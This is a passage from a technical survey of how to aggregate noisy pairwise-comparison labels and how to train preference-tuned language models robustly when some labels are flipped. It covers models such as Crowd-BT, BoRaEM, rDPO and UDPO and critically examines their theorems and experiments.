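| C | 60% | 64% |

A small amount of shared error makes B look better than A. We can't detect this from the data, because three reliabilities can be chosen to match the three agreement rates exactly. More annotators would let us check the fit, but not rule out a misconception that most of them share. Medical researchers have the same difficulty when they compare diagnostic tests without a perfect reference test. Torrance (1994), in *Latent Class Analysis of Diagnostic Tests*, studied how dependent errors affect the estimates.

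### Two models of an unreliable comparison

Agreement between annotators is harder to measure with comparisons, because few pairs have more than one label. Chen, Bennett and colleagues (2013), in *Pairwise Ranking Aggregation in a Crowdsourced Setting*, asked 624 annotators which of two texts was harder to read. They collected 12,728 comparisons of 491 texts, which form about 120,000 possible pairs. If scores estimated from other comparisons place one text far above another, an annotator who ranks them the other way is probably wrong, even if nobody else compared those two texts.

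Chen and colleagues proposed Crowd-BT, which gives each annotator s a flip rate ε_s. For a margin m, the probability of choosing the higher-scoring item is

(1 − ε_s)·σ(m) + ε_s·σ(−m).

This mixes a correct Bradley–Terry model with a reversed one. Another approach multiplies the margin m by the annotator's competence β_s, which gives σ(β_s·m). *Rank Aggregation via Heterogeneous Thurstone Preference Models* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2019) derives this form by assuming that each person perceives the scores with a different amount of random error.

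In both models, some annotators guess at random and others choose the lower-scoring item more often than not. The models differ most on clear-cut pairs. The table compares an annotator with a flip rate of 0.235 and one with a competence of 0.5, who are equally accurate at a margin of 1.

| Margin | Crowd-BT | Competence model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62% | 62% |
| 2 | 70% | 73% |
| 4 | 76% | 88% |
| 8 | 76% | 98% |

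In Crowd-BT, an annotator's probability of answering correctly never rises above 1 − ε_s, however large the score margin. This suits someone who misclicks or misreads the instructions. The competence model lets the probability approach 100 per cent as the margin grows, which suits someone who misses small differences but notices large ones. It also penalises mistakes on easy pairs more heavily: a wrong answer at a margin of 8 has a loss of 4.0, compared with 1.4 under Crowd-BT, so one slip can make a good annotator look much worse. Neither model lets a person's attention vary with the items.

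On the reading data, Crowd-BT ordered 69.8 per cent of text pairs correctly, compared with 68.2 per cent for the ordinary Bradley–Terry model. A model related to the competence model, but which doesn't allow negative values, reached 68.6 per cent. Crowd-BT also rated about half of the annotators as perfect, although they averaged only 20 comparisons each. These estimates are at the edge of the allowed range, like the error rates of 0 and 1 in Dawid and Skene's work.

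### Fitting scores and competences together

Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Signal in the Spam*, introduced BoRaEM, an EM algorithm for the competence model. For a comparison in which worker s chose item w over item l, the likelihood is σ(z), where

z = β_s(r_w − r_l).

The unknown competence multiplies the unknown scores, so the likelihood can have several peaks. BoRaEM simplifies the problem by adding an auxiliary Pólya–Gamma random variable for each comparison. Given these variables, the log-likelihood is quadratic in z.

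1. The expectation step replaces each auxiliary variable with its average under the current estimates, κ = tanh(z/2) / (2z), or 1/4 when z is zero.
2. The maximization step looks for the scores and competences that maximize the sum of z − κz² over all comparisons, with κ held fixed. It alternates between the competences and the scores, because each has an exact solution when the other is fixed.

If d is the current score of the chosen item minus that of the rejected item, the update for a worker's competence is

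β_s = (sum of d) / (2 × sum of κd²).

Suppose a worker compared four pairs, each with a score difference of 1, and chose the higher-scoring item three times. The values of d are 1, 1, 1 and −1. Starting from a competence of 0.8, κ is 0.237 and the update gives 2 / (2 × 0.95), or 1.05. With the scores fixed, repeated updates approach 1.10, where the model gives the worker a 75 per cent chance of choosing the higher-scoring item, which matches the worker's record. A worker who is usually wrong gets a negative competence, so the algorithm counts their choices in reverse.

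In practice, Shejole and colleagues add a penalty that pulls competences towards zero. With their default setting, the first update in this example gives 0.51 instead of 1.05, so an annotator with only four comparisons has less influence. They also rescale the scores after each round, because doubling every score and halving every competence leaves the likelihood unchanged. The estimates therefore show annotators' relative competence, and a value of 1 no longer necessarily means an ideal annotator. *Efficient Bayesian Inference from Noisy Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) had already combined the Bradley–Terry model with rater quality and exact EM updates.

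### What the BoRaEM theorem proves

The convergence analysis puts the product of each worker's competence and each item's score in a matrix X = βrᵀ, with one row per worker and one column per item. Every row is a multiple of the same list of scores, so the matrix has rank one. Each comparison involves the difference between two entries in one row. Completing the square turns the maximization step into a least-squares problem in which each difference should be close to 1/(2κ).

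This allows Shejole and colleagues to use a known result about recovering low-rank matrices. They draw two conclusions:

- The likelihood never falls from one round to the next, and the estimates converge to a stationary point, where small changes no longer improve the likelihood to first order.
- Within one maximization step, every local optimum is close to the best solution for that step. The bound on the distance depends on how far a certain reference matrix is from having rank one.

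Neither conclusion shows that BoRaEM finds the true scores. Setting every score and competence to zero also gives a stationary point, even though the model then treats every choice as a coin toss. The reference matrix in the bound also differs from the true matrix, since its entries reproduce every recorded choice, including the wrong ones, with a difference of about 2. It could have rank one only if all of a worker's comparisons involved the same difference in score.

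The second conclusion also needs strong assumptions:

- Workers and items are drawn independently and uniformly at random.
- Competences are between −1 and 1, and scores are between −0.1 and 0.1. Even an ideal worker comparing the best item with the worst is then right at most 55 per cent of the time.
- No worker's comparisons form a loop, such as A with B, B with C, and A with C.
- The comparisons preserve the size of every low-rank matrix to within about 0.5 per cent, a property called restricted isometry.

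Loops of comparisons cause contradictions even when a worker is perfectly consistent. If someone prefers A to B, B to C, and A to C, the reference matrix requires a difference of about 2 for each choice. The first two choices put A about 4 above C, but the third puts A only about 2 above C.

However, the ban on loops contradicts restricted isometry whenever there are at least three items. With three items, a worker can compare only two of the three pairs, such as A with B and B with C. For a row of (1, 0, −1), the squared entries add up to 2, and so do the squared differences between compared items. For (1, −2, 1), the totals are 6 and 18. The ratio of the two totals is 1 for the first row and 3 for the second, so no common scaling can bring the totals within 0.5 per cent of each other for both rows.

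The two conditions also require incompatible sample sizes. With the constants in the proof, restricted isometry requires more than 270,000 comparisons for every combination of worker and item, while the ban on loops allows fewer than one. The second conclusion therefore does not apply to any realistic dataset. The first still holds because it depends on standard properties of EM.

Some datasets come close to meeting the assumption that no worker's comparisons form a loop. In FaceAge, where workers judged which of two people was older, each worker made about 61 comparisons among 9,150 photographs. If the pairs were chosen at random, a typical worker's comparisons would rarely form a loop. But Jin and colleagues asked each of 199 workers to compare the populations of 16 pairs of countries drawn from a list of 15. Fifteen countries allow at most 14 pairs without a loop, so every worker who answered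 all 16 violated the assumption.

Uniform sampling is also wasteful, and many projects choose pairs deliberately. In *E3mo-Bench* (Gao, Jia and colleagues, 2026), half of the comparisons involved videos with uncertain but similar scores, 30 per cent used reference videos with known scores, and 20 per cent linked different parts of the scale.

Jin and colleagues prove a guarantee closer to recovery of the true scores and competences. Their algorithm adjusts the two in small alternating steps. If it starts near the true values, it converges to them, up to a statistical error that shrinks as the number of comparisons grows. With n items and m annotators who each make k comparisons, the squared error is on the order of n² log(mn²)/(mk).

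The theorem applies only if the starting estimates are already close to the truth. The distance between the initial and true scores must be less than half the length of the true score vector, and the initial competences must be within half of the smallest absolute true competence of their true values. If even one worker guesses at random, that worker's true competence is zero, so the allowed error in the competences is also zero. Jin and colleagues start their experiments with equal scores for all items, which is always too far from the true scores for the theorem to apply. They list finding a provably good starting point as future work.

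### The reversed ranking fits equally well

If every score and every competence changes sign, each product β_s(r_w − r_l) stays the same. The likelihood is therefore the same for a crowd of mostly honest workers and a crowd of mostly dishonest ones with the opposite ranking, and more data of the same kind do not help. Crowd-BT has the same ambiguity when every score changes sign and each ε_s is replaced by 1 − ε_s.

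Chen and colleagues demonstrated the problem in a simulation with 100 annotators and 100 items. They started Crowd-BT either by assuming that every annotator was perfect or by testing each one on five pairs with known answers. The table gives the percentage of item pairs in the correct order.

| Average annotator accuracy | Bradley–Terry | Crowd-BT, all assumed perfect | Crowd-BT, five test pairs each |
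|---|---|---|---|
| 91% | 88.2 | 89.9 | 89.9 |
| 67% | 80.0 | 86.9 | 86.9 |
| 50% | 54.2 | 84.9 | 85.0 |
| 33% | 17.1 | 10.9 | 89.7 |
| 17% | 14.4 | 12.2 | 87.8 |

When the annotators' average accuracy was 33 per cent, Crowd-BT without test pairs ordered only 10.9 per cent of pairs correctly. Reversing its ranking would have raised this to about 89 per cent, so the ranking was mostly right except for its direction. Shejole and colleagues write that Crowd-BT requires known answers to start, but Chen and colleagues recommend them only when bad annotators dominate.

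An honest majority does not always ensure that the estimated reliabilities have the right sign. Bonald and Combes choose the sign by assuming that the average reliability is positive. Six annotators who are right 55 per cent of the time have a total reliability of 0.6. Adding a seventh who is wrong 90 per cent of the time, with a reliability of −0.8, makes the average negative. Their method would then treat the six honest annotators as dishonest.

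BoRaEM starts every competence at 0.8, which amounts to assuming that most workers are honest. Shejole and colleagues report identical performance when they start at −0.8. This is surprising because a negative start should reverse every later estimate and produce the opposite ranking. Their description of the algorithm includes no step that would undo the reversal.

In their main simulations, Shejole and colleagues draw competences uniformly between −1 and 1, so honest and dishonest workers are equally likely. The labels then contain no information about which direction of the ranking is correct, so any method should reverse it about half the time over many draws. Yet they report consistently high scores for BoRaEM. A single lucky draw of competences could explain this, as could a sign correction that they didn't report.

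### Experiments with real workers and added spammers

Shejole and colleagues used FaceAge, which has 250,249 comparisons from 4,091 workers, and a version of Chen and colleagues' reading data with 11,763 comparisons of 472 texts. The table gives the percentage of item pairs that each method ordered correctly and its running time on FaceAge. FactorBT, from *Aggregation of pairwise comparisons with reduction of biases* (2019), accounts for irrelevant influences such as an item's position on the screen. HBTL is Jin and colleagues' method.

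| Method | FaceAge | Reading | Seconds on FaceAge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry | 79.01 | 68.04 | 0.9 |
| FactorBT | 79.16 | 69.47 | 169 |
| Crowd-BT | 79.17 | 70.02 | 138 |
| HBTL | 79.20 | 69.53 | 83 |
| BoRaEM | 79.21 | 69.59 | 6.6 |

BoRaEM and HBTL fit the same model, so we would expect their accuracy to be similar. BoRaEM's clearest advantage is speed. On FaceAge, modelling annotator competence improved on Bradley–Terry's accuracy by only 0.2 points, perhaps because the dataset's creators had already removed workers who failed test questions with large age gaps. The gain was larger on the reading data, where Crowd-BT did best.

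Shejole and colleagues then added artificial spammers to FaceAge until they made up 44.4 per cent of all workers. The spammers chose at random, always picked the same side of the screen, or reversed the correct answer, and a further test mixed all three types. BoRaEM and the two methods of Jin and colleagues were the most robust, followed by Crowd-BT and FactorBT, while Bradley–Terry lost much of its accuracy.

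These tests support using competence models against spam, but spammers made up less than half of the workforce, where a positive start is most likely to find the right direction. The spammers also didn't share a mistaken belief about the photographs, such as that everyone with grey hair is old.

Jin and colleagues' simulations, with 20 items and nine workers, suggest that the estimated ranking can come out reversed even when most workers are honest. They compared the estimated and true rankings using Kendall's tau, which is 1 for a perfect match and −1 for a complete reversal. In one sparse setting with only honest workers, tau averaged 0.805, with a standard deviation of 0.051. When three of the nine workers were adversarial, the average fell to 0.709 and the standard deviation rose to 0.380. Six reversed rankings in the 100 runs would produce almost exactly these numbers.

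The results with real workers were less dramatic. On the country data, Bradley–Terry had a correlation of 0.752, Crowd-BT 0.771, and HBTL 0.790. With 15 countries, each increase corresponds to one more pair in the right order.

Estimating competence can also make the scores worse when data are scarce. In simulations without adversaries, Shejole and colleagues found that Bradley–Terry beat BoRaEM, HBTL and Crowd-BT when there were few comparisons. With 500 workers and 2,000 comparisons, the other three methods had to estimate each worker's competence from about four choices. *Aggregate-then-Calibrate for Human-centered Assessment with Theoretical Guarantees* (2026) uses Crowd-BT with a "virtual annotator" to stabilize such estimates. Chen and colleagues introduced this device, in which a perfect annotator compares every item with an imaginary item and records one win and one loss. It keeps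 the scores finite when comparisons are sparse, but it adds no evidence about which real annotators are reliable.

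## Correcting preference training for a known flip rate

When a dataset does not record who gave which label, a developer cannot estimate each annotator's accuracy. The simplest alternative is to assume one flip rate ε for all labels. Ray Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024) used this assumption in *Provably Robust DPO* to build robust DPO, or rDPO, an early attempt to prove that a practical method of preference training works despite wrong labels. *ROPO* offered a different guarantee in the same year. The correction in rDPO comes from a loss that Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues introduced for class labels in 2013.

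### Three losses on one comparison

Let m be the margin of a recorded comparison, which is the score of the chosen answer minus the score of the rejected one. Plain DPO uses the logistic loss ℓ(m) = −log σ(m). Conservative DPO, or cDPO, which Eric Mitchell proposed in 2023, treats each label as probably right instead of certainly right. This is a form of label smoothing, and it averages the losses for the two possible labels:

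cDPO: (1 − ε)·ℓ(m) + ε·ℓ(−m).

rDPO subtracts the second loss instead of adding it, and rescales the result:

rDPO: ((1 − ε)·ℓ(m) − ε·ℓ(−m)) / (1 − 2ε).

Because ℓ(−m) = ℓ(m) + m, cDPO reduces to the DPO loss plus εm, which penalizes large margins, while rDPO reduces to the DPO loss minus εm/(1 − 2ε), which favors them.

Suppose the flip rate is 0.4 and the model already prefers the better answer by a margin of 2. With a correct label, the DPO loss is 0.13.

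| Loss | Correct label (60%) | Flipped label (40%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.13 | 2.13 | 0.93 |
| cDPO | 0.93 | 1.33 | 1.09 |
| rDPO | −3.87 | 6.13 | 0.13 |

Only the rDPO loss equals the clean loss on average, and it does so at every margin. But its two possible values are 10 apart, so a reliable average requires many labels.

### Why smoothing shrinks the margins

On average, smoothing has the same effect as flipping the labels a second time. If annotators flip 40 per cent of labels and cDPO then treats each label as 40 per cent likely to be wrong, the effective flip rate is 2 × 0.4 × 0.6, or 48 per cent. The table shows the margins each method would reach with unlimited labels on a single pair.

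| True margin | DPO | cDPO | rDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.19 | 0.04 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.31 | 0.06 | 2 |
| 4 | 0.39 | 0.08 | 4 |

All three methods still favor the better answer, but DPO and cDPO shrink the margin, which determines how far training moves the language model. With β = 0.1, a margin of 1 multiplies the odds of the better answer over the worse one by e¹⁰, or about 22,000, relative to the reference model. The shrunken margins multiply those odds by 6.4 for DPO and 1.4 for cDPO.

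Smoothing still helps limit overconfidence. On a comparison that appears only once, plain DPO raises the margin without limit, whereas cDPO stops raising it at 0.41 when ε is 0.4. Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* describes both corrections as options in TRL, a software library for training language models, so developers can easily try them.

### A push that never fades

Each training step raises the probability of the recorded winner relative to the recorded loser, in proportion to a weight. For DPO the weight is σ(−m), the probability the model currently gives to the opposite choice. cDPO subtracts the flip rate ε from this weight, and rDPO adds ε/(1 − 2ε), which is 2 when ε is 0.4.

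| Margin | DPO | cDPO | rDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 0.98 | 0.58 | 2.98 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 2.50 |
| 4 | 0.02 | −0.38 | 2.02 |

When the model already orders a pair correctly by a margin of 4, a correct label raises the margin with a weight of 2.02 and a flipped label lowers it with a weight of 2.98. If 60 per cent of labels are correct, these updates nearly cancel on average, leaving a net weight of 0.02, the same as with clean data. Ray Chowdhury and colleagues describe the individual updates as more aggressive than DPO's, in the right direction for correct labels and the wrong direction for flipped ones.

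This balance requires several labels per pair, or a model that has to treat similar pairs alike. When a comparison appears only once, nothing cancels the constant weight of 2. The loss is then about −2m for a large margin m, so it is about −20 at a margin of 10 and falls without limit as the margin grows.

A larger dataset does not necessarily prevent this. At a large margin m, each label that agrees with the model adds about −2m to the total loss, and each label that contradicts it adds about 3m. If the margins are equal, the total is negative whenever fewer than 40 per cent of the recorded labels contradict the model. Scaling up all the scores then lowers the loss without limit. A large language model can easily reach this point by memorizing many of the flipped labels.

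The theorems assume bounded parameters and scores, which caps the margin and so excludes the problem. In the main experiment, training stopped after 1,000 steps of 16 comparisons each, or 1.6 passes through the 10,000 training comparisons, so the model had little time to memorize them.

A different loss can also remove the problem. Ray Chowdhury and colleagues point out that their correction also works for reward models, for rankings of several answers, and for other preference-training methods such as IPO, which uses the squared loss (m − 1/2)². The corrected IPO loss works out as

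m² − m/(1 − 2ε) + 1/4.

This has a minimum at a finite margin, 2.5 when ε is 0.4, so training doesn't push the margins up without limit, even if the model memorizes every label.

### What the theorems assume and prove

The first theorem bounds the distance between the trained policy's parameters and those of the optimal policy. The optimal policy here is the one that best balances a high true score against staying close to the reference model, so another policy could have a higher average score. The theorem assumes the following:

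- The flip rate is known and below one half.
- Flips are independent of the prompt, the answers and the other labels.
- Before any flips, people's choices follow the Bradley–Terry model.
- The optimal policy is among the policies that training can reach, and the parameters and scores are bounded.

The result is simplest for a log-linear policy. In such a policy, the logarithm of an answer's probability is a weighted sum of d fixed features, plus a constant that depends only on the prompt. If the comparisons provide information about every feature, then with high probability

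parameter error ≤ C / (γβ(1 − 2ε)) · √(d/n), up to a small term for the confidence level.

Here n is the number of labels, C is an unspecified constant, and γ is the smallest slope of the logistic function over the margins the assumptions allow.

The second theorem uses the parameter error to bound how far the policy's average true score can fall below the optimal policy's. It applies to log-linear policies and requires good coverage, meaning that the reference model's answers vary in every direction of the feature space. If the reference model never cites a source, for example, comparisons of its answers cannot show how much people value citations. The shortfall is at most the parameter error times a factor that grows with √κ, where κ is larger when coverage is poorer. The general bound also has a term that shrinks only as n to the power −1/4, so halving that term takes 16 times as many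 labels. Ray Chowdhury and colleagues drop this term when the observed comparisons cover the features well.

A language model is not log-linear in the required sense. Ray Chowdhury and colleagues suggest treating the last layer's inputs as the features and its weights as the parameters, but this is exact only for one-token answers. In longer answers, the model rescales its probabilities for each token by an amount that depends on the earlier tokens and the weights, so the log-probability of the whole answer is not a weighted sum of fixed features.

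The first theorem also covers neural policies, but the bound then has an extra term that measures how strongly the network curves as its parameters change. That term doesn't depend on the number of labels, so the bound does not shrink to zero however many the developer collects, as Ray Chowdhury and colleagues acknowledge. They write that similar reasoning would give a reward bound for neural policies, but they do not prove one.

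### The cost of flips and the cost of everything else

Since the main error term is proportional to 1/((1 − 2ε)√n), matching the bound for clean labels takes 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many noisy labels. That is 2.8 times as many at a flip rate of 0.2 and 25 times at 0.4.

This compares two upper bounds, and the actual effect of label noise can be larger. For a single pair with many independent labels, we can calculate how many more labels are needed to estimate the margin as precisely as with noise-free labels.

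| Flip rate | True margin 0 | True margin 2 | True margin 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.6 | 2.3 | 9 |
| 0.2 | 2.8 | 5.2 | 26 |
| 0.4 | 25 | 58 | 341 |

The theorem's factor is exact for close calls but too low for clear-cut pairs. With clean labels, the margin in a clear-cut pair can be estimated from how often people choose the worse answer, but those choices are rare and hard to distinguish from flips. Determining only which answer is better takes far fewer labels than estimating the margin.

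The constant γ matters much more than the flip rate. If an answer's log-probability, apart from a constant for each prompt, always lies between −α₀ and α₀, then

γ = 1 / (2 + e^(4βα₀) + e^(−4βα₀)).

Suppose the log-probabilities of different answers to a prompt range from −100 to 0, which is quite possible for answers of about 100 words. Then α₀ is at least 50. With β = 0.1, as in the experiments, γ is about 2 × 10⁻⁹. The number of labels grows with 1/γ², so this adds a factor of about 2 × 10¹⁷, which is far larger than the factor of 25 for flips.

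The number of labels needed is impractical even under much milder assumptions. If margins never exceed 2, γ is about 0.1. If the policy also has 1,000 features and κ is 1,000, keeping its reward within 0.1 of the optimal policy's on a scale from 0 to 1 would take about a trillion clean labels, ignoring constants.

### The original experiments

Ray Chowdhury and colleagues first tested rDPO on film reviews from IMDb. They fine-tuned GPT-2 large, a language model from 2019, to write positive continuations of reviews from their first 20 tokens. A separate sentiment classifier provided the true score. They counted a pair of continuations as clean if the scores differed by more than 0.1, and labelled the higher-scoring one the winner. They then flipped 40 per cent of the labels. The table shows the average score of the trained models' reviews. SLiC is another preference-training method, whose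 loss is zero once the margin is large enough.

| Method | 200 steps | 400 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO on clean labels | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| DPO | 0.93 | 0.72 | 0.88 |
| cDPO | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.83 |
| IPO | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.82 |
| SLiC | 0.94 | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| rDPO | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

rDPO matched DPO on clean labels throughout, while smoothing did worse than no correction. When they trained a separate reward model and then used reinforcement learning, the average score was 0.78 without correction, 0.87 with smoothing and 0.94 with the rDPO correction. Smoothing therefore helped there.

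The random flips fit the theorem, but the clean labels do not follow the Bradley–Terry model. The option the classifier scored higher always won, even when its lead was only slightly more than 0.1. The optimal margin for such a pair is infinite, which bounded parameters cannot produce. In addition, the trained model was a neural network, for which there is no proven reward bound.

Part of rDPO's advantage may come from moving further from the reference model, which DPO could also do with a smaller β. Because the labels were deterministic before flipping, unlimited data with 40 per cent flips would bring DPO to a margin of 0.41 on each pair and cDPO to 0.08, while rDPO's margin would keep growing. At the β of 0.1 used for all three, these margins would multiply the odds of the better review by about 58 for DPO and 2.2 for cDPO, and without limit for rDPO. The average scores have the same order.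 Ray Chowdhury and colleagues did not report how far each model moved or whether its reviews were still well written.

The second test used human preference labels from Anthropic's HH collection, whose true flip rate is unknown. Ray Chowdhury and colleagues tried rates from 0.1 to 0.4 and chose 0.1 because it gave the best accuracy on part of the test data. Accuracy depends only on which answer scores higher, so it is a poor guide to the flip rate, and the chosen value is not an estimate of the share of wrong labels. The trained models' answers were compared with the preferred answers in the dataset, and the table shows the percentage improvement in win rate over the starting model.

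| Method | GPT-2 large | Llama-2-7B |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 22.2 | 45.8 |
| cDPO | 18.3 | 39.2 |
| rDPO | 24.3 | 51.2 |

A Llama-2 chat model judged the first comparison and GPT-4 judged the second, so the two columns are not comparable. rDPO was best in both, but its two-point lead on GPT-2 is hard to interpret without error bars. None of the theorem's assumptions about the labels is known to hold for these data.

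### Low error without a correction

Later theorems drop some of these assumptions but need others. Im and Li's guarantee of low error on clean labels requires neither a corrected loss nor a known flip rate. It covers ordinary DPO, IPO and SLiC after a limited number of training steps, so it doesn't assume that training finds the exact minimum. The guarantee can hold even though DPO's margins are biased, because random flips shrink the margins without reversing them.

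In exchange, the theorem needs the narrow setting from the first section, in which prompts form two clusters and answers are one token long. With representations of dimension d, the error is at most a constant times

exp(−dc² / (5(2 + c))),

where c measures how tightly each cluster is concentrated. At d = 512, the exponential is 0.00004 for c = 0.5 but 0.47 for c = 0.125, so with loose clusters the bound says almost nothing. With loose or poorly separated clusters, the number of labels needed also grows at least as 1/(c²(1 − 2ε)²), ignoring logarithmic factors, so flips have a similar cost to that in the rDPO theorem.

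Im and Li tested this prediction by fully fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B on statements about two behaviours and flipping up to half of the labels. They measured separation as the distance between the average representations of each behaviour's two groups of statements, which was 5.1 for wanting to remove safety precautions and 18.3 for the other behaviour. As the flip rate rose, accuracy on the first behaviour soon began to fall almost steadily towards 50 per cent, while accuracy on the second stayed high up to a larger flip rate. An instruction-tuned version of the model separated the groups better and was more robust, while a smaller model separated them less well and was less robust.

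Separation is easy to measure before training, so Im and Li suggest using it to decide whether a dataset needs a noise-robust method. However, they do not analyse corrected losses such as rDPO, so their theorem cannot show how much these losses would help.

### Neural reward models and clear preferences

*Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks* (Luo, Ge and colleagues, 2025) drops the assumption that the true score is a weighted sum of known features. The score only has to be bounded and smooth, and the theorem accounts for the network's inability to represent it perfectly. The theorem also covers some alternatives to the Bradley–Terry model, including ones that allow ties.

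The theorem concerns regret, which is the average true score lost by choosing the answer that the reward model ranks highest. Regret is smaller when people have clear preferences. This clarity is represented by a parameter α between 0 and 1, and a higher α means that close calls between the best answer and the others are rarer. If the reward model's mean squared error is E, the regret is at most a constant times E^(1/(3 − 2α)). Ignoring the constant, an E of 0.01 gives a bound of about 0.22 at α = 0, which places no restriction on close calls, 0.1 at α = 0.5, and close to 0.01 as α approaches 1.

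Because the score can take almost any shape, the bound on E shrinks slowly. Ignoring logarithmic factors, it shrinks as n^(−s/(d + 2s)), where s is the smoothness of the score and d is the number of input dimensions. For s = 1 and d = 10, halving the bound takes 4,096 times as many comparisons. Language model inputs have thousands of dimensions, so the bound gives no useful guarantee for them unless the score has some simpler structure.

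The theorem still requires coverage, which here means enough comparisons to connect all the answers in a fixed set. It also assumes that training finds the best-fitting network. A language model writes its own answers, which is harder than choosing from a fixed set, so the regret bound does not apply directly to the trained policy.

The theorem does not cover random flips, even when their rate is known, because it requires the chance of choosing the worse answer to fall to zero as the margin grows. With flips, that chance never falls below ε. Luo and colleagues did, however, run a simulation that amounts to random flips. They made between 10 and 80 per cent of comparisons ambiguous by redrawing the probability of each choice at random between 0.4 and 0.6. On average, those labels are coin tosses and so are wrong half the time, which has the same effect as a flip rate between 0.05 and 0.4.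 Regret rose and became more variable as the ambiguous share increased.

### When an upper limit on the flip rate is enough

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences*, try to remove the need for an exact flip rate. They propose one loss in two versions, URM for reward models and UDPO for direct preference training:

−log((e^m + a) / (e^m + 1)), where a = ε/(1 − ε).

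Apart from a constant, this is the ordinary log-loss for a label that is correct with probability 1 − ε:

−log((1 − ε)·σ(m) + ε·σ(−m)).

This loss has the same form as Crowd-BT with a single flip rate for all annotators. Ray Chowdhury and colleagues called it biased in 2024 because its average over random label flips does not equal the clean loss. Wang and colleagues call it unbiased because it is minimized at the correct margins. Both descriptions are correct, since they use different definitions of bias. With the right flip rate and unlimited labels, this loss and rDPO give the same margins.

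They behave very differently on limited data. At ε = 0.4, the new loss stays between 0 and 0.41, so memorizing labels cannot lower it forever. The weight it gives a pair is greatest near a margin of zero, at about 0.10, and falls to 0.01 at a margin of −4. A flipped label that strongly contradicts the model therefore has little influence, but so does a correct label on a pair that the model has badly wrong, which makes a good starting model more important.

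Wang and colleagues prove that the minimum remains correct if the assumed flip rate is higher than the true one. A developer would then need only an upper limit on the flip rate, and the true rate could vary between comparisons as long as it stayed below that limit.

Wang and colleagues state that rDPO does not tolerate overestimates of the flip rate in this way. On a clear-cut pair, however, rDPO's average loss still falls as the model becomes more confident in the right answer, even when the flip rate is overestimated. It falls without limit, whereas their loss levels off.

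The proof assumes that, without flips, people would always choose the same answer. Under the Bradley–Terry model, overestimating the flip rate distorts the margins. Suppose the true margin is 1 and the flip rate is 0.2. Then 64 per cent of labels favor the better answer. If the developer assumes a flip rate of 0.4, even a certain preference should produce only 60 per cent of labels for the better answer. The fitted margin therefore grows without limit, and the model treats a fairly close preference as certain. The theory also applies only to unlimited data and gives no bound for a finite number of labels or for the trained policy's reward.

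Wang and colleagues compared the losses on newer models, flipping extra labels in HH and the TL;DR summarization dataset. The table gives the percentage win rates of the trained Llama-3.2-3B models against the starting model, with GPT-5 as the judge.

| Method | HH, none added | HH, 40% flipped | TL;DR, none added | TL;DR, 40% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 85.4 | 69.8 | 72.2 | 56.1 |
| cDPO | 85.3 | 70.9 | 69.6 | 57.0 |
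| rDPO | 88.0 | 84.4 | 85.9 | 77.3 |
| UDPO | 90.8 | 85.6 | 86.3 | 77.2 |

rDPO held up well here, and on this model UDPO was only slightly better overall. With the smaller Qwen-3-1.7B, UDPO's average lead over rDPO was larger, at 79.4 to 74.5 per cent.

The corrections made much less difference when used to train separate reward models, which picked the best of 20 answers written by the starting model. For Llama-3.2-3B, the average win rate was 75.5 per cent with the ordinary loss, 75.7 with either smoothing or the rDPO correction, and 79.4 with URM. The choice of answer depends only on the order of the scores, so shrunken margins do no harm, whereas in DPO they limit how far the model moves. The small gain from rDPO here therefore fits the idea that much of its benefit in DPO comes from restoring the size of the margins. This does not explain URM's lead of almost four points, which may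 come from the small weight URM gives to labels that strongly contradict the model.

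## Finding which individual preference labels are wrong

Knowing the flip rate makes it possible to correct the average effect of wrong labels, but not to tell which labels to distrust. If each pair has only one label and there is no record of who gave it, the main evidence left is the model's own scores. A label that strongly contradicts them may be wrong. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu, 2026) presents RW-DPO, a method that uses this evidence to estimate the reliability of every comparison during training. The paper proves that RW-DPO finds nearly all flipped labels under certain conditions. In the paper's language-model test, RW-DPO caught fewer than a third of the flips, but it still did better with flipped labels than DPO did with clean ones.

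### What to do with a suspicious label

DPO gives the most influence to the labels that most contradict the model. Earlier methods reduce that influence in different ways.

ROPO treats high loss as a sign that a label may be wrong. It alternates between training the model and discarding the fixed share of pairs, usually 20 per cent, that have the highest loss. It reuses the discarded prompts by having the model write new answers to them and treating an original answer as better than a new one. Its loss combines the DPO loss with a larger multiple of the sigmoid loss σ(−m), where m is the margin of the recorded label.

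*ROPO* proves that its algorithm converges and that flipped labels do not change the minimum of the sigmoid part of its loss, as long as the flip rate is below one half. Luo and colleagues list only the convergence proof in their comparison of guarantees. The second proof relies on the constant-sum property that also protects classifiers trained on same-or-different labels, and it does not cover the full loss. Neither proof shows that the labels ROPO discards are the wrong ones. In a test on summaries with artificial flips, ROPO would discard the fifth of pairs with the highest loss, but only 60 per cent of those pairs had flipped labels. When pairs were ranked by DPO loss instead, the figure was 34 per cent.

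R3M absorbs the contradiction in an extra term. Bukharin, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, add a number δ to the margin of each comparison, so the probability of the recorded label becomes σ(m + δ). Training charges a penalty of λ|δ|, and the best value is

δ = max(log(1/λ − 1) − m, 0).

Whenever δ is positive, the comparison's weight in training is exactly λ, so R3M in effect caps every label's influence. The table compares these weights for ROPO's standard setting and for R3M with λ = 0.3.

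| Margin of the recorded label | DPO | ROPO, before discarding | R3M |
|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 0.98 | 0.31 | 0.30 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.30 |
| 4 | 0.02 | 0.07 | 0.02 |

Bukharin and colleagues prove that R3M's error vanishes if the share of corrupted labels shrinks to zero as the data grow. Luo and colleagues object that collecting more data does not make this share shrink. The theorem also sets the penalty to 1/n in a loss averaged over n comparisons, which corresponds to λ = 1 in the formula above. At that value every δ is zero, so R3M becomes ordinary reward-model training. The theorem therefore shows that a vanishing share of bounded errors does little harm to ordinary training, but not that R3M can identify those errors.

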